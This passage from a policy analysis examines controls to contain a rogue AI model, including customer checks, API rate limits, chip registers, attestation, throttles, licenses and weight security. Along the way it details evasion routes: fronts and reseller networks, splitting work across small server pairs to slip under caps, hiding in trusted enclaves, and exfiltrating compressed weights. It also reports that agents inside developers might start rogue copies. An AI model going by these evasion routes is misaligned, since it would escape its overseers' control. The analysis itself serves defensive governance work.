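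Even if a system is good, most of the customers it flags will be innocent. Suppose 20,000 customers worldwide rent enough chips to need a check, one of them is a front for a rogue model, and the system wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Investigators would then have to clear about 200 honest customers to find the front. That is manageable if each case begins with a phone call. If the provider suspends accounts automatically, about 200 honest customers would lose their servers, and some may be running services that other people depend on.

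### What banks have learned

Customer checks at banks show how expensive such a system can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. FinCEN, the US agency that enforces the rules, had $229 million in the 2024 federal budget, including funding for 350 staff.

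Checking compute customers should cost far less than checking bank customers, because there are far fewer compute providers than banks. But Egan and Heim, who expected a low burden, assumed that only a handful of developers would reach the threshold and that providers would have the resources of Microsoft or Google. A threshold low enough to matter for inference would cover hundreds of smaller companies. A shared checking service, funded by a small charge on each chip-hour, might suit them better than separate compliance departments.

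Banks also have international arrangements that compute providers lack. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. A separate network connects 166 national financial intelligence units. Egan and Heim recommend an equivalent body for compute, because a customer refused in one country could otherwise rent in another. Heim and colleagues consider making access to advanced chips conditional on adopting the identity checks. They warn that this could damage the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners stay ahead in chipmaking. Countries may also have less reason to cooperate than they do over terrorist financing, because a government that doubts the risks of AI could attract business by not requiring the checks.

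A law requiring these checks and limits would also need enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply, as did customers' attempts to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should be willing to impose serious penalties from the start, and might also pay rewards to employees who report violations. For rogue models, regulators could add test purchases, in which inspectors pose as suspicious customers and see which providers rent to them. A provider that fails such a test can fix its checks before a rogue model exploits the weakness.

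## Identity checks and usage limits for model APIs

A model API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to a model and get an answer back. The provider keeps the weights, decides which model replies and receives every request, whereas a customer who rents a server can run any model on it. An agent working through an API needs a new answer for each step, so the provider can stop it at its next step by closing the account. GPU rental companies can cut customers off just as quickly, but they usually see only that the chips are busy.

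### When a rogue model would need an API

API controls matter most when a developer is still selling access to the rogue model. Nobody would then have to steal the weights. A small program on a cheap server could use an API key, the secret string that identifies a paying customer, to get instructions from the model at every step. The developer would not control the program, but the model would still be running on the developer's chips, and canceling the key would cut off the program's access. If the model were dangerous no matter who used it, the developer and the cloud companies that resell it could stop selling access to it.

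Limits on API customers, like those on GPU customers, do little to constrain agents that work inside the developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that such agents plausibly had both a motive and the ability to start a rogue deployment.

A rogue model on outside machines might also do routine work with its own weights and pay for a stronger model's help with the few problems it cannot solve. Providers could deny it that help, but the rogue model's own copies would keep running.

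API controls have no effect on a model that runs its own weights on its own machines and needs no help. Its work never passes through an API provider, so no provider can inspect that work or stop it by closing an account.

### What providers check and limit

Anthropic asks for proof of identity when a customer wants certain capabilities or as part of routine platform checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. As with GPU rental, a person acting for a rogue model could pass these checks using their real identity. The published list does not include the organization's owners or the source of its money, which the proposed checks on GPU customers would cover.

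Providers also use tiers to cap customers' monthly spending. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists three paid tiers, and customers move up automatically as they buy credit. Customers who have bought $5 of credit in total can spend up to $500 a month. The cap rises to $5,000 after $100 in purchases and to $200,000 after $500. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. Anthropic promotes customers based on their usage history and account standing, and may start new ones below the published limits, so a new customer should find it harder to reach the top tier quickly than at OpenAI.

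Both companies also limit how fast a customer can use tokens. OpenAI's top tier allows 40 million tokens a minute for its leading models. Anthropic's allows 800,000 output tokens a minute for its Fable 5 models and 2 million for Opus 5.5. Anthropic sets these limits separately for each group of models, so a customer using every group on the published list could receive 16.8 million output tokens a minute.

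The limits have become looser. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, recorded that OpenAI's top tier required $1,000 in purchases, compared with $500 now. Anthropic's top tier then allowed 2 million input tokens a minute, and most of its models now allow 10 million. The companies use rate limits to share out capacity as well as to prevent abuse, so they have a commercial reason to raise them whenever they add chips. A regulator who wants a limit to contain a rogue model would have to set that limit separately.

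Large customers can also exceed the published limits. Anthropic's custom tier has no monthly cap, and OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers enterprises capacity on top of their rate limits. These customers deal with a sales or account team, which gives the provider a chance to ask questions. Customers can also get around a limit by going through a cloud company. Amazon sells GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, under quotas tied to the customer's Amazon account, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, so someone with accounts at both companies could use two sets of limits. Anthropic sets the limits for Claude Platform on AWS, another Amazon service, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, so a customer's total use should be easier to add up there.

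Access to the most capable models can be more restricted. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public, and reaching a spending tier at OpenAI does not by itself give a customer access to every model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that seven Chinese companies covertly harvested Claude's answers to train their own models, but it reports no attempts against Mythos. The restricted access may well have helped prevent them. But a customer who encounters strong safeguards on one model can switch to another. Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

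Suspension can be automatic. When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, further requests fail until the next month begins or the customer gets a higher limit. OpenAI's customers can set their own lower limit that blocks requests, or an alert that notifies them but lets spending continue. The blocking limit is the better choice for customers worried about theft.

### How many copies one account can buy

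Each copy of the illustrative model writes 50 tokens a second, which is 3,000 a minute or about 130 million in a 30-day month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so one copy's output costs about $6,500 a month. The table shows how much a single top-tier account allows. The last two rows use GPT-6 Astra's prices.

| Limit on one account | Copies' worth of output | Accounts for 1,000 copies |
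|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 40 million tokens a minute | 13,300 | 1 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5: 2 million output tokens a minute | 670 | 2 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 models: 800,000 output tokens a minute | 270 | 4 |
| $200,000 a month, counting output only | 31 | 33 |
| $200,000 a month, for agents on long tasks | 9 | About 115 |

The first row is an upper bound, because OpenAI's limit also counts the text the model reads. In the last row, each agent rereads 128,000 stored tokens for every 1,000 it writes. The reading costs 12.8 cents at the discounted price of $1 per million tokens, and the writing costs 5 cents. Customers who accept slower processing pay half price, which would double the numbers of copies in the last two rows.

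The monthly cap is therefore much tighter than the speed limit for work that goes on all month, but it does less to limit a short burst. At 40 million output tokens a minute, an account would spend $2,000 a minute and reach its cap in 100 minutes, doing the work of 13,300 copies during that time. OpenAI does slow down sudden increases. It advises customers who reach about 1 million input tokens a minute to raise traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing from 1 million to 40 million would take over two hours, which gives automatic monitoring some time to react.

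Cost is probably a stronger obstacle than either limit. Buying a thousand copies' worth of output through an API costs about $6.5 million a month, not counting charges for input. A rogue model with its own weights could run a thousand copies on about 250 rented chips for less than $500,000 a month, so it has little reason to buy most of its inference through an API.

Occasional help costs far less. One very hard problem might take 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000, the monthly limit for an OpenAI customer who has bought $100 of credit. A cap low enough to prevent such use would also stop a lot of ordinary software development.

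### Stolen keys and fraudulent accounts

An intruder who steals an API key gets its owner's usage limits and good reputation. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March 2026 and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, that sum would pay for about 130 copies running continuously for three weeks. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information.

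METR's staff were slow to notice because their evaluations normally use enormous numbers of tokens and produce many error messages. They also received no bill, because the model's developer had given METR free credits, and nobody could have set a spending limit on this kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. Providers should put a hard limit on every key, including those given to trusted partners with free credit, because heavy use looks most normal on those accounts.

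The fraudulent accounts at Anthropic are a harder problem because they show that a determined buyer can get heavy use of a model without stealing one large account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged over 16 million requests and answers with Claude for three Chinese companies. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

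By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, the company had counted 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. Either the campaign continued on a large scale or Anthropic had at first seen only part of it.

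These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). But Anthropic can count requests to its own servers more reliably than it can identify who sent them, and the count is what matters for a rogue model. If the average answer was 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, the peak traffic attributed to Alibaba equaled the output of 700 to 1,400 copies of the illustrative model, and whoever sent it bought that output from a provider that was trying to prevent such purchases.

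Limits on each account could hardly have stopped this. At the peak, each account averaged fewer than 900 requests a day. In a separate case, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. Lower spending tiers would not help much either. If every account were capped at $500 a month, a thousand copies would need about 13,000 accounts, which is fewer than the reselling network was running in February.

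A rogue model could become a customer of a reseller network instead of building its own. But resellers have their own staff, bank accounts and suppliers, and an investigation that shuts one down cuts off all its customers at once. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them before acting, so that it can remove the whole group.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early signs that new methods have cut the data distillation campaigns harvest by about 90% to 99%. That figure may not apply to a rogue model buying help, because some of the defenses, such as summarizing Claude's reasoning, make the answers less useful for training another model but would still give working code to a customer who only wants that.

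### Reading requests or linking accounts

Providers can detect a rogue customer by checking what it asks or how its accounts behave, and they already do some of both. OpenAI uses automated checks to block harmful responses from GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, to find attempts to copy its models.

Checking each request works best when a single request is dangerous in itself. A rogue model could buy a lot of help without sending a dangerous request, because a request to debug a program or draft a contract looks the same whoever sends it. Anthropic ran into this problem with the fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and such prompts looked suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

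Monitoring each query also affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does, as Ansari notes in a survey of ways to govern inference. Some of the people affected may never have chosen the provider. Anthropic found that Xiaomi had replayed its own users' conversations to Claude, including the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people. An investigator looking into those accounts would see all of this information.

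Linking accounts relies more on payment methods, network addresses and the timing of requests, which Anthropic used to connect many of the accounts it banned. This information reveals less about what people are writing, but it can still identify them, and Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers. When ID checks began, some Claude users also feared what would happen to their data, according to TechRadar. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the identity documents and that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, for example during an appeal.

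For the same loss of privacy, linking accounts seems more likely to find a rogue model than reading requests. Providers could compare account details routinely and have staff read requests only when a group of accounts looks suspicious. Many honest groups would also match, such as a university that pays for hundreds of researchers with one card, so providers should ask account holders about a match before banning them. The comparison would also have to include accounts at the cloud companies that resell the models, because the networks Anthropic described already spread their traffic between Anthropic's API and other companies' platforms.

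Ansari points out that identity checks are harder for APIs than for large training customers, because programs generate huge numbers of small requests. Basing the check on monthly spending makes more sense. A full check of owners and payment sources for customers who spend more than $5,000 a month across linked accounts would not affect most small developers. An operator who stayed below that threshold would need about 1,300 accounts to get a thousand copies' worth of output.

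All of this depends on which records providers keep. OpenAI offers approved API customers an option called Zero Data Retention, which protects confidential work but leaves less for investigators to examine. A rule could allow the option and still require providers to keep account details, payment records and daily token totals, which they need for billing anyway. A month of such records would have covered the whole METR theft, but some incidents are discovered much later. One in Anthropic's own testing happened in January and came to light only in August. A year would therefore be a safer minimum for these records, with a much shorter period for the text of requests.

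## Controlling which models a data center runs

A rogue model that breaks into a server never becomes a customer, so checks on customer accounts can't catch it. Controls on the machines apply regardless of who is paying, or whether anyone is. A regulator would probably build them in this order: a register of chips, reports of what the chips are doing, proof of which model they are running, a list of models they may run, caps on how fast they may run them, and licenses without which the chips slow down or stop. Most of these controls depend on the ones before, and the later ones require more from the operator.

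### A register of chips and sites

A register would record the serial number, owner and location of every data center AI chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty hardware controls for feasibility and considers a register to need engineering work rather than new research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so registration could begin at a small number of sites.

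Nvidia now has the closest thing to a live register of GPU locations. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud providers outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool to prove where their rented-out GPUs are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia will also send inspectors to check in person, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The rule is meant to stop smuggling, so it doesn't cover American providers, although most of the world's capacity is in the United States.

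Congress is considering something similar in the Chip Security Act, which may become part of the annual defense bill. Companies would have to verify where chips are through inspections, their own statements or signals from the chips. Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's claim that Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it. The version a House committee passed in March covers only chips outside the United States and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to act. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) also objects that it allows "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

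Location signals rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond of the server sending the number, the chip is at most 150 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

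A register would tell an official whom to call and which chips should respond to later checks, but it would not stop a rogue model, because a chip in the right building can still run anything. It should list the tenant, the landlord and a contact who can be reached at night. It should also record the chips' memory and configuration, because peak speed alone does not determine how much work they can do. The forum post *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai* describes an Nvidia design that gets more work out of the same peak speed by giving the memory-heavy and arithmetic-heavy parts of inference to different chips. The operator would have to file an entry and update it when something moves.

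### Reports of what the chips are doing

Cloud companies' existing billing and monitoring records would be enough for a first version of this kind of monitoring, which Ansari rates as deployable now. A regulator could have operators add to these records the name of the model each customer says it is running, and compare the declared jobs with the work the chips did.

Suppose operators of a site with 1,000 chips measure 150,000 busy chip-hours in a week, but the declared jobs add up to only 147,312. The missing 2,688 chip-hours are what sixteen chips use in a week, enough to run the illustrative 1-trillion-parameter model. If the measurements were accurate to better than 2%, this comparison would expose a rogue copy that had not altered the logs, but it would miss one running inside a declared job under another model's name.

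*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a check that relies less on the operator's word. Equipment at the data center's connection to the outside world would compute a hash of all traffic in and out. A hash is a short number calculated from a file or message, and changing one bit of the input gives a completely different number. An auditor could later ask the operator to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. Unexplained traffic is a promising sign to look for because a rogue model has to send messages to achieve much outside the building. However, the operator would have to keep very thorough records, and the proposal doesn't specify which jobs to allow or how to check that the declared ones follow the rules.

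### Proof of which model is running

Attestation would replace the customer's claims with a statement signed by the chip. Nvidia's H100 has a trusted execution environment, an area isolated from the rest of the machine, including the owner's software. The chip can sign a statement about the software that started up, using a private key fused into it at the factory. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) lists what such a statement should cover for a language model: hashes of the weights, the serving code and any rules that steer the output, as well as the time and the settings for choosing each word.

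*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a commercial version of this kind of check. Microsoft's Azure runs a language-model service inside a trusted execution environment and publishes which versions of the model, the serving software and the standing instructions it has approved. The service is meant to reassure customers about privacy, and they choose it voluntarily, but a regulator would need much the same check.

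The illustrative model needs sixteen GPUs, but in April Ansari reported that GPU versions of this technology did not yet support jobs spread across several GPUs. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Zero-knowledge proofs would instead let anyone check a computation without trusting the chip, but generating them is still far too slow for leading models.

Auditors could also rerun a sample of requests and check whether the answers match the originals to the last bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes this method, in which the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights and how it divided the model between chips. Rounding differs slightly with hardware and software, so the comparison reveals a substituted model or even a different setup. The checking takes only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, regardless of the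 operator's size.

If 16 of a data center's 10,000 chips were secretly answering customers with a different model, about 0.16% of answers would fail an audit, and a random sample of 1,900 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But an intruder has no reason to record its own work in the customer log, so auditors would also need the traffic record.

### An approved-model list, from registration to refusal

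With attestation in place, a data center could refuse to run any model that is not on an approved list. Suppose someone copies the illustrative model out of its developer's research cluster and tries to run it on two servers rented from a GPU cloud.

1. Developers have already registered the models they want data centers to run. For each one, the regulator has reviewed the safety tests and put the hashes of the weights and serving code on the list. This model was still under test, so nobody has registered it.
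2. The cloud has registered its chips, along with the public keys that match the private keys inside them.
3. The customer uploads 1 TB of weights. The servers compute the hash as they read the file, which takes a little over three minutes at 5 GB a second.
4. The chips sign a statement containing the hash and send it to a checking service.
5. The service finds no match and issues no permit. The servers refuse to load the weights into the chips' memory, and the cloud's staff get an alert with the account name. The customer can register the model or appeal.
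6. If the customer gets around the serving software, sixteen registered chips are drawing power without sending a statement. The cloud has an hour to explain or disconnect them.

The last step matters most, because attestation reveals nothing about machines that don't attest. The scheme works only if silence counts as a refusal.

The first problem is that changing a single parameter changes a model's hash, so a list of banned models would be almost useless. A list of approved models works better because it blocks any model not on it, but it would also block many legitimate ones. Customers fine-tune models all the time, and converting a model from 8-bit to 4-bit weights also changes its hash. Reviewing every version would create an enormous backlog. If customers could register their own versions without review, a front company could register the rogue model as one of its own versions. A regulator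 could automatically approve versions that differ only slightly from a listed model, but a small change may be enough to remove a model's safety training.

The rogue model might also be on the list already. If it is a released product, every copy has an approved hash, including any copy that is working against its developer. The regulator could remove the entry, but that would also stop the lawful copies. The list would be even less useful in a developer's research cluster, where training changes the weights, and therefore the hash, at every step. The models in the 2026 test incidents were running where their developers had put them, and no list of this kind would have stopped them.

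False alarms would be frequent if the check were used worldwide. The chips sold by the end of 2025 would make about 1.26 million groups of sixteen chips. If each group loaded a model once a day and the check wrongly blocked one load in 10,000, about 126 customers a day would lose service because of a faulty update or a clerical mistake. If it wrongly blocked one in 100, about 12,600 would. Operators would sensibly begin by issuing alerts without blocking models, but then a rogue model could keep running until somebody read the alert.

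A dishonest operator could attest one row of servers and leave another off the register. Surprise inspections, traffic records and reruns would make this harder but not impossible. But most companies hosting a rogue model would be its victims and would want the check to succeed.

Cloud companies sell trusted execution environments so that customers can hide their work from the host, but a rogue model could also hide in one. The regulator could allow confidential jobs only where the chip reports to the host whether the model's hash is on the list, without revealing the weights or the requests. A developer with a secret model would still have to tell the regulator that it exists.

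Older chips can't sign attestations. Auditors could check some of them by rerunning logged requests, which needs no special hardware. Exempting older chips would be risky even if few were left. If 1% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 lacked attestation, that would still equal about 200,000 H100s, more than 40 times the 4,600 chips that the highest estimate says are needed to match the output of 10,000 people.

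### Caps on speed and volume

A cap would let a model run but limit how much it does. Developers already limit their customers this way through API accounts, and a cap on machines would extend such limits to models that run their own weights.

The best-known proposal, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), would limit any AI model to 10^27 FLOP of total compute and an inference speed of 10^20 FLOP per second. Operators would report models running above 10^18 FLOP per second, which the essay equates to about 1,000 H100s, so the speed cap equals about 100,000 H100s. At four long-running copies per chip, that many chips could run 400,000 copies of the illustrative model. The cap is more than 20 times the highest estimate above, 4,600 chips, and would have to be about 700 times lower to hold the model below the lowest estimate, 140 chips.

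That calculation uses the chips' peak speed, which Aguirre accepts as an approximation for a model running steadily. If inspectors counted only the 10^13 FLOP per second that each copy needs, the cap would allow 10 million copies.

The enforcement plan has a larger gap because hardware above 10^18 FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" only if high-speed links join it into a single cluster. A pair of eight-chip servers has about one-sixtieth of that computing power, so a rogue model could run on hundreds of separate pairs without needing permission. The legal cap might still treat all the copies as one system, but no individual machine could detect that the system had exceeded the cap.

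Aguirre set these numbers to prevent superintelligence, and a high ceiling makes sense for that purpose. He concedes that compute limits are a blunt tool and, unless they are quite low, are unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. A cap low enough to contain a rogue model would also stop the large services that lawful customers use, unless it applied only to models not on an approved list.

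Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, explain how a chip could enforce a variable cap. Unusually, they assume that the adversary may be the AI model itself, with control of the host's software, so they put the throttle in circuits that software cannot reach. They simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system one at a time. Making the chip's shared cache eight times slower to respond cut performance by 80% when the model was generating text, but had almost no effect when it was processing its input. Cutting the same cache to an eighth of its size did the reverse. A designer would therefore want both controls. Either takes full effect in well under a millisecond and adds very little circuitry.

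After an 80% cut, a rogue model could still run, but it would need five times as many chips for the same work, so a thousand copies would take about 1,250 chips instead of 250. That could give investigators more time. But the throttle requires new chips and a separate mechanism to trigger it. Ma and Forzani suggest a signed command from a trusted authority, or a detector on the chip that recognizes dangerous behavior. The detector would depend on advances in understanding what models are doing internally.

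### Licenses that expire

With an expiring license, a chip slows down or stops unless someone renews its permission. Ansari describes a scheme in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its license runs out. Two servers that had been generating 1,200 tokens a second would then generate 12, which is slow even for one copy of a model. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying. In a more ambitious design, up to 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would check the license independently, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

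*Keep the Future Human* proposes licensing inference in small amounts, by time, FLOP or tokens, so that withholding the next permit turns the model off. Several authorities could share this power, with a chip requiring signatures from, say, three of the five.

Licenses work best against stolen or smuggled chips, because whoever holds the chips can't openly renew the licenses. But an honest company would unknowingly keep renewing the license for a server running a rogue model. Licenses would stop that model only if renewal required attestation that the server was running an approved model, or if an official knew which chips to exclude. With monthly renewal, a model could run for up to a month after the authority decided to stop it, but with daily renewal, a fault at the licensing authority could slow down a country's data centers by the next morning.

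Aguirre is optimistic about timing and argues that existing chips have the hardware for a first version. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread. If work started now, the chips would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The two views are partly compatible, because an update to existing chips might resist an intruder with only software access, while the longer schedule is for chips that can resist an owner with a laboratory.

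That difference favors containment, because many of the attacks that worry hardware engineers involve probing the chip, disturbing its voltage or cutting its circuits, which a model on a remote server can't do without human help. The model can still look for flaws in the license software or try to steal the key that signs the licenses, which would let it renew the license on every chip it used. Politics may be a harder obstacle, because whoever holds that key can disable other countries' computers, and Ansari expects many governments to reject such an arrangement.

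### Designs that restrain only training

Several well-known hardware proposals would do almost nothing to a rogue model, because their purpose is to prevent large training runs.

One way to control which models a data center runs is to limit the links between its chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fixed groups of chips, or pods, with fast connections inside and slow ones to the outside. It also describes a looser version with an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect. One proposal would allow less than 1 GB a second outside the pod. Training a leading model with the usual methods needs far more than that, but sixty copies of a model each writing 50 tokens a second produce about 12 KB of text a second, so they could exchange everything they wrote using a tiny fraction of the limit. The limit may not last against training either,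 since *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects its effectiveness to diminish rapidly as developers learn to train across slow connections.

Another approach is to test whether a machine is training or running a model. Software that reads signs such as power draw, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, according to Ansari, though nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Researchers are also trying to do this from outside the machine. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current an H200 chip draws, including during training hidden inside declared inference. These tests would help against a rogue model only if it tried to train a successor, because otherwise they would correctly show that the machine was just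 running a model.

Inference-only chips are the least suitable of these controls against a rogue model that already exists, because the model could run on them as well as on any other chip, and possibly more cheaply. They are bad at training, so a country that agreed not to train large models could buy them and keep its AI services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such chips are one to four years away, and warns that some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, could probably be repurposed for training.

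### How ready the controls are

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues also rated many of these measures as high, medium or low. High means no technical obstacle remains, medium means real-world use would take significant effort, and low means no working prototype exists.

| Measure | Ansari, April 2026 | Barnett and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Near-term | High |
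| Inspecting data centers | Deployable | High |
| Location checks by the chip | Near-term in software; needs research in tamper-resistant hardware | Low |
| Monitoring jobs through software | Deployable if the operator cooperates | Low |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term for a site; speculative on the chip | High for a site; low on the chip |
| Attestation, metering and licenses in the chip | Mostly needs research | Low |
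| Inference-only chips | Not rated | Medium |

They agree that inspectors and paperwork are ready and that controls inside the chip are not. They disagree mainly about software monitoring. Barnett and colleagues worry that operators could subvert it, while Ansari rates it assuming they won't. Nvidia's new requirement suggests the low rating for location checks is out of date, at least for cooperative owners.

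Ansari's *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, applies a similar method to inference. It assesses twenty mechanisms: six that monitor inference, seven that verify claims about it and seven that enforce limits. Ansari relied on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of Amazon, and rated fifteen mechanisms as currently deployable, two as near-term (two to three years away), two as needing five to ten years of research, and one as speculative. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

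A control counts as "deployable" here if a major provider uses the underlying technology commercially, whether or not the control would withstand someone trying to defeat it. Most of the fifteen, such as token counts, output filters and account suspension, govern access to a provider's own service, which a rogue model running its own weights doesn't need. The mechanisms that would identify a model on a machine were rated less ready. Attestation of inference was rated near-term, and a signed certificate for each output was rated as needing research. The attestation rating may be a little harsh, because Ansari excluded Azure, the provider with the published list of approved versions, for mostly reselling OpenAI's models.

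Ansari then tested each mechanism against adversaries at three levels of capability in four roles: the developer, the company operating the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes the model. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against a low-capability user. Against an operator with a state's resources, seventeen were inadequate and three gave only partial protection: attestation, cryptographic signatures on a model's use of tools, and rate limits. A state can run models on its own machines, where a provider's meters and filters have no effect.

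A rogue model on rented or stolen servers is in the operator's role, so it has much of a state operator's advantage without a state's resources. Even against an operator of medium capability, only attestation and signed tool use were adequate. But unlike a state, the model usually doesn't own the data center. An honest company still controls the power, the network and the software that starts each job, and it can refuse to run weights it doesn't recognize. If the model also takes over that software, the only technical barriers left are those inside the chip, which are the least developed.

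## Controlling the weights instead of the chips

Controls on machines try to stop a rogue model after its weights have arrived somewhere they shouldn't be. A developer or government can also control the weights themselves by guarding the file, removing stolen copies, or limiting the hardware a stolen copy can run on.

Controls on weights work best before the first copy gets out. The illustrative model's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive and cost almost nothing to copy, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. A chip, by contrast, stays in one building, and an hour of its time spent on one job is not available for another. A rogue model will also keep needing chips, so officials can start controlling them late and still achieve something.

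### While the developer holds the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), provides the usual standard for protecting weights and draws on interviews with 32 security and AI experts. It defines five security levels by how capable an attacker the developer could stop. Level 4 is for attacks by states. A developer at that level no longer trusts ordinary software at critical points, builds the main protections into hardware and maintains four independent layers of security. A developer at level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. This requires eight layers, and weights not in production use must stay on a completely isolated network.

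RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the best state hackers.

Leading developers are still low on this scale. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Level 3 is enough to keep out cybercriminals but not skilled government hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The rating comes from two people familiar with the matter, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, also said on the record that neither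 fully meets level 3. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers.

The admission about insiders matters most for a rogue model, because a misaligned model working inside the company already has an account, permissions and some knowledge of the systems. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) class such models as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect defenses against state attackers to cover much of the problem, and they leave measures specific to misaligned models to a later version.

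Their draft is the most detailed plan for reaching level 5. They want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach it within six months of deciding to. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would be in a single building and run only software that the developer had tested and signed. AI agents would run research experiments elsewhere on the network. An agent that can't run unapproved software near the weights would find it hard to start an unmonitored copy of itself. Redwood Research considers this kind of copying harder to prevent than theft.

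The plan has two large drawbacks. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make training across several sites infeasible. The plan also needs chips that can keep data secret from the computer they are plugged into, without that computer's help. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can't yet do this, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop. The plan is also meant for models used inside the company, since a model that answers the public needs some connection to the outside world.

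### Limits on outbound data

A cap on outbound data is simpler and doesn't require the developer to predict how an attack will work. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can steal more than 10 GB. Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the cap in hardware, so it holds even if nobody notices the theft.

The illustrative model's 1 TB of weights is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, sending them out takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days. A thief who first compresses the weights from 8 bits each to 4 halves these times. The last column of the table shows how many copies of the model could send out all their output over the same link, if each generates 50 tokens a second and a token takes four bytes.

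| Outbound limit | Time for 1 TB | Time for 500 GB | Copies whose text fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 62,500 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 625 |

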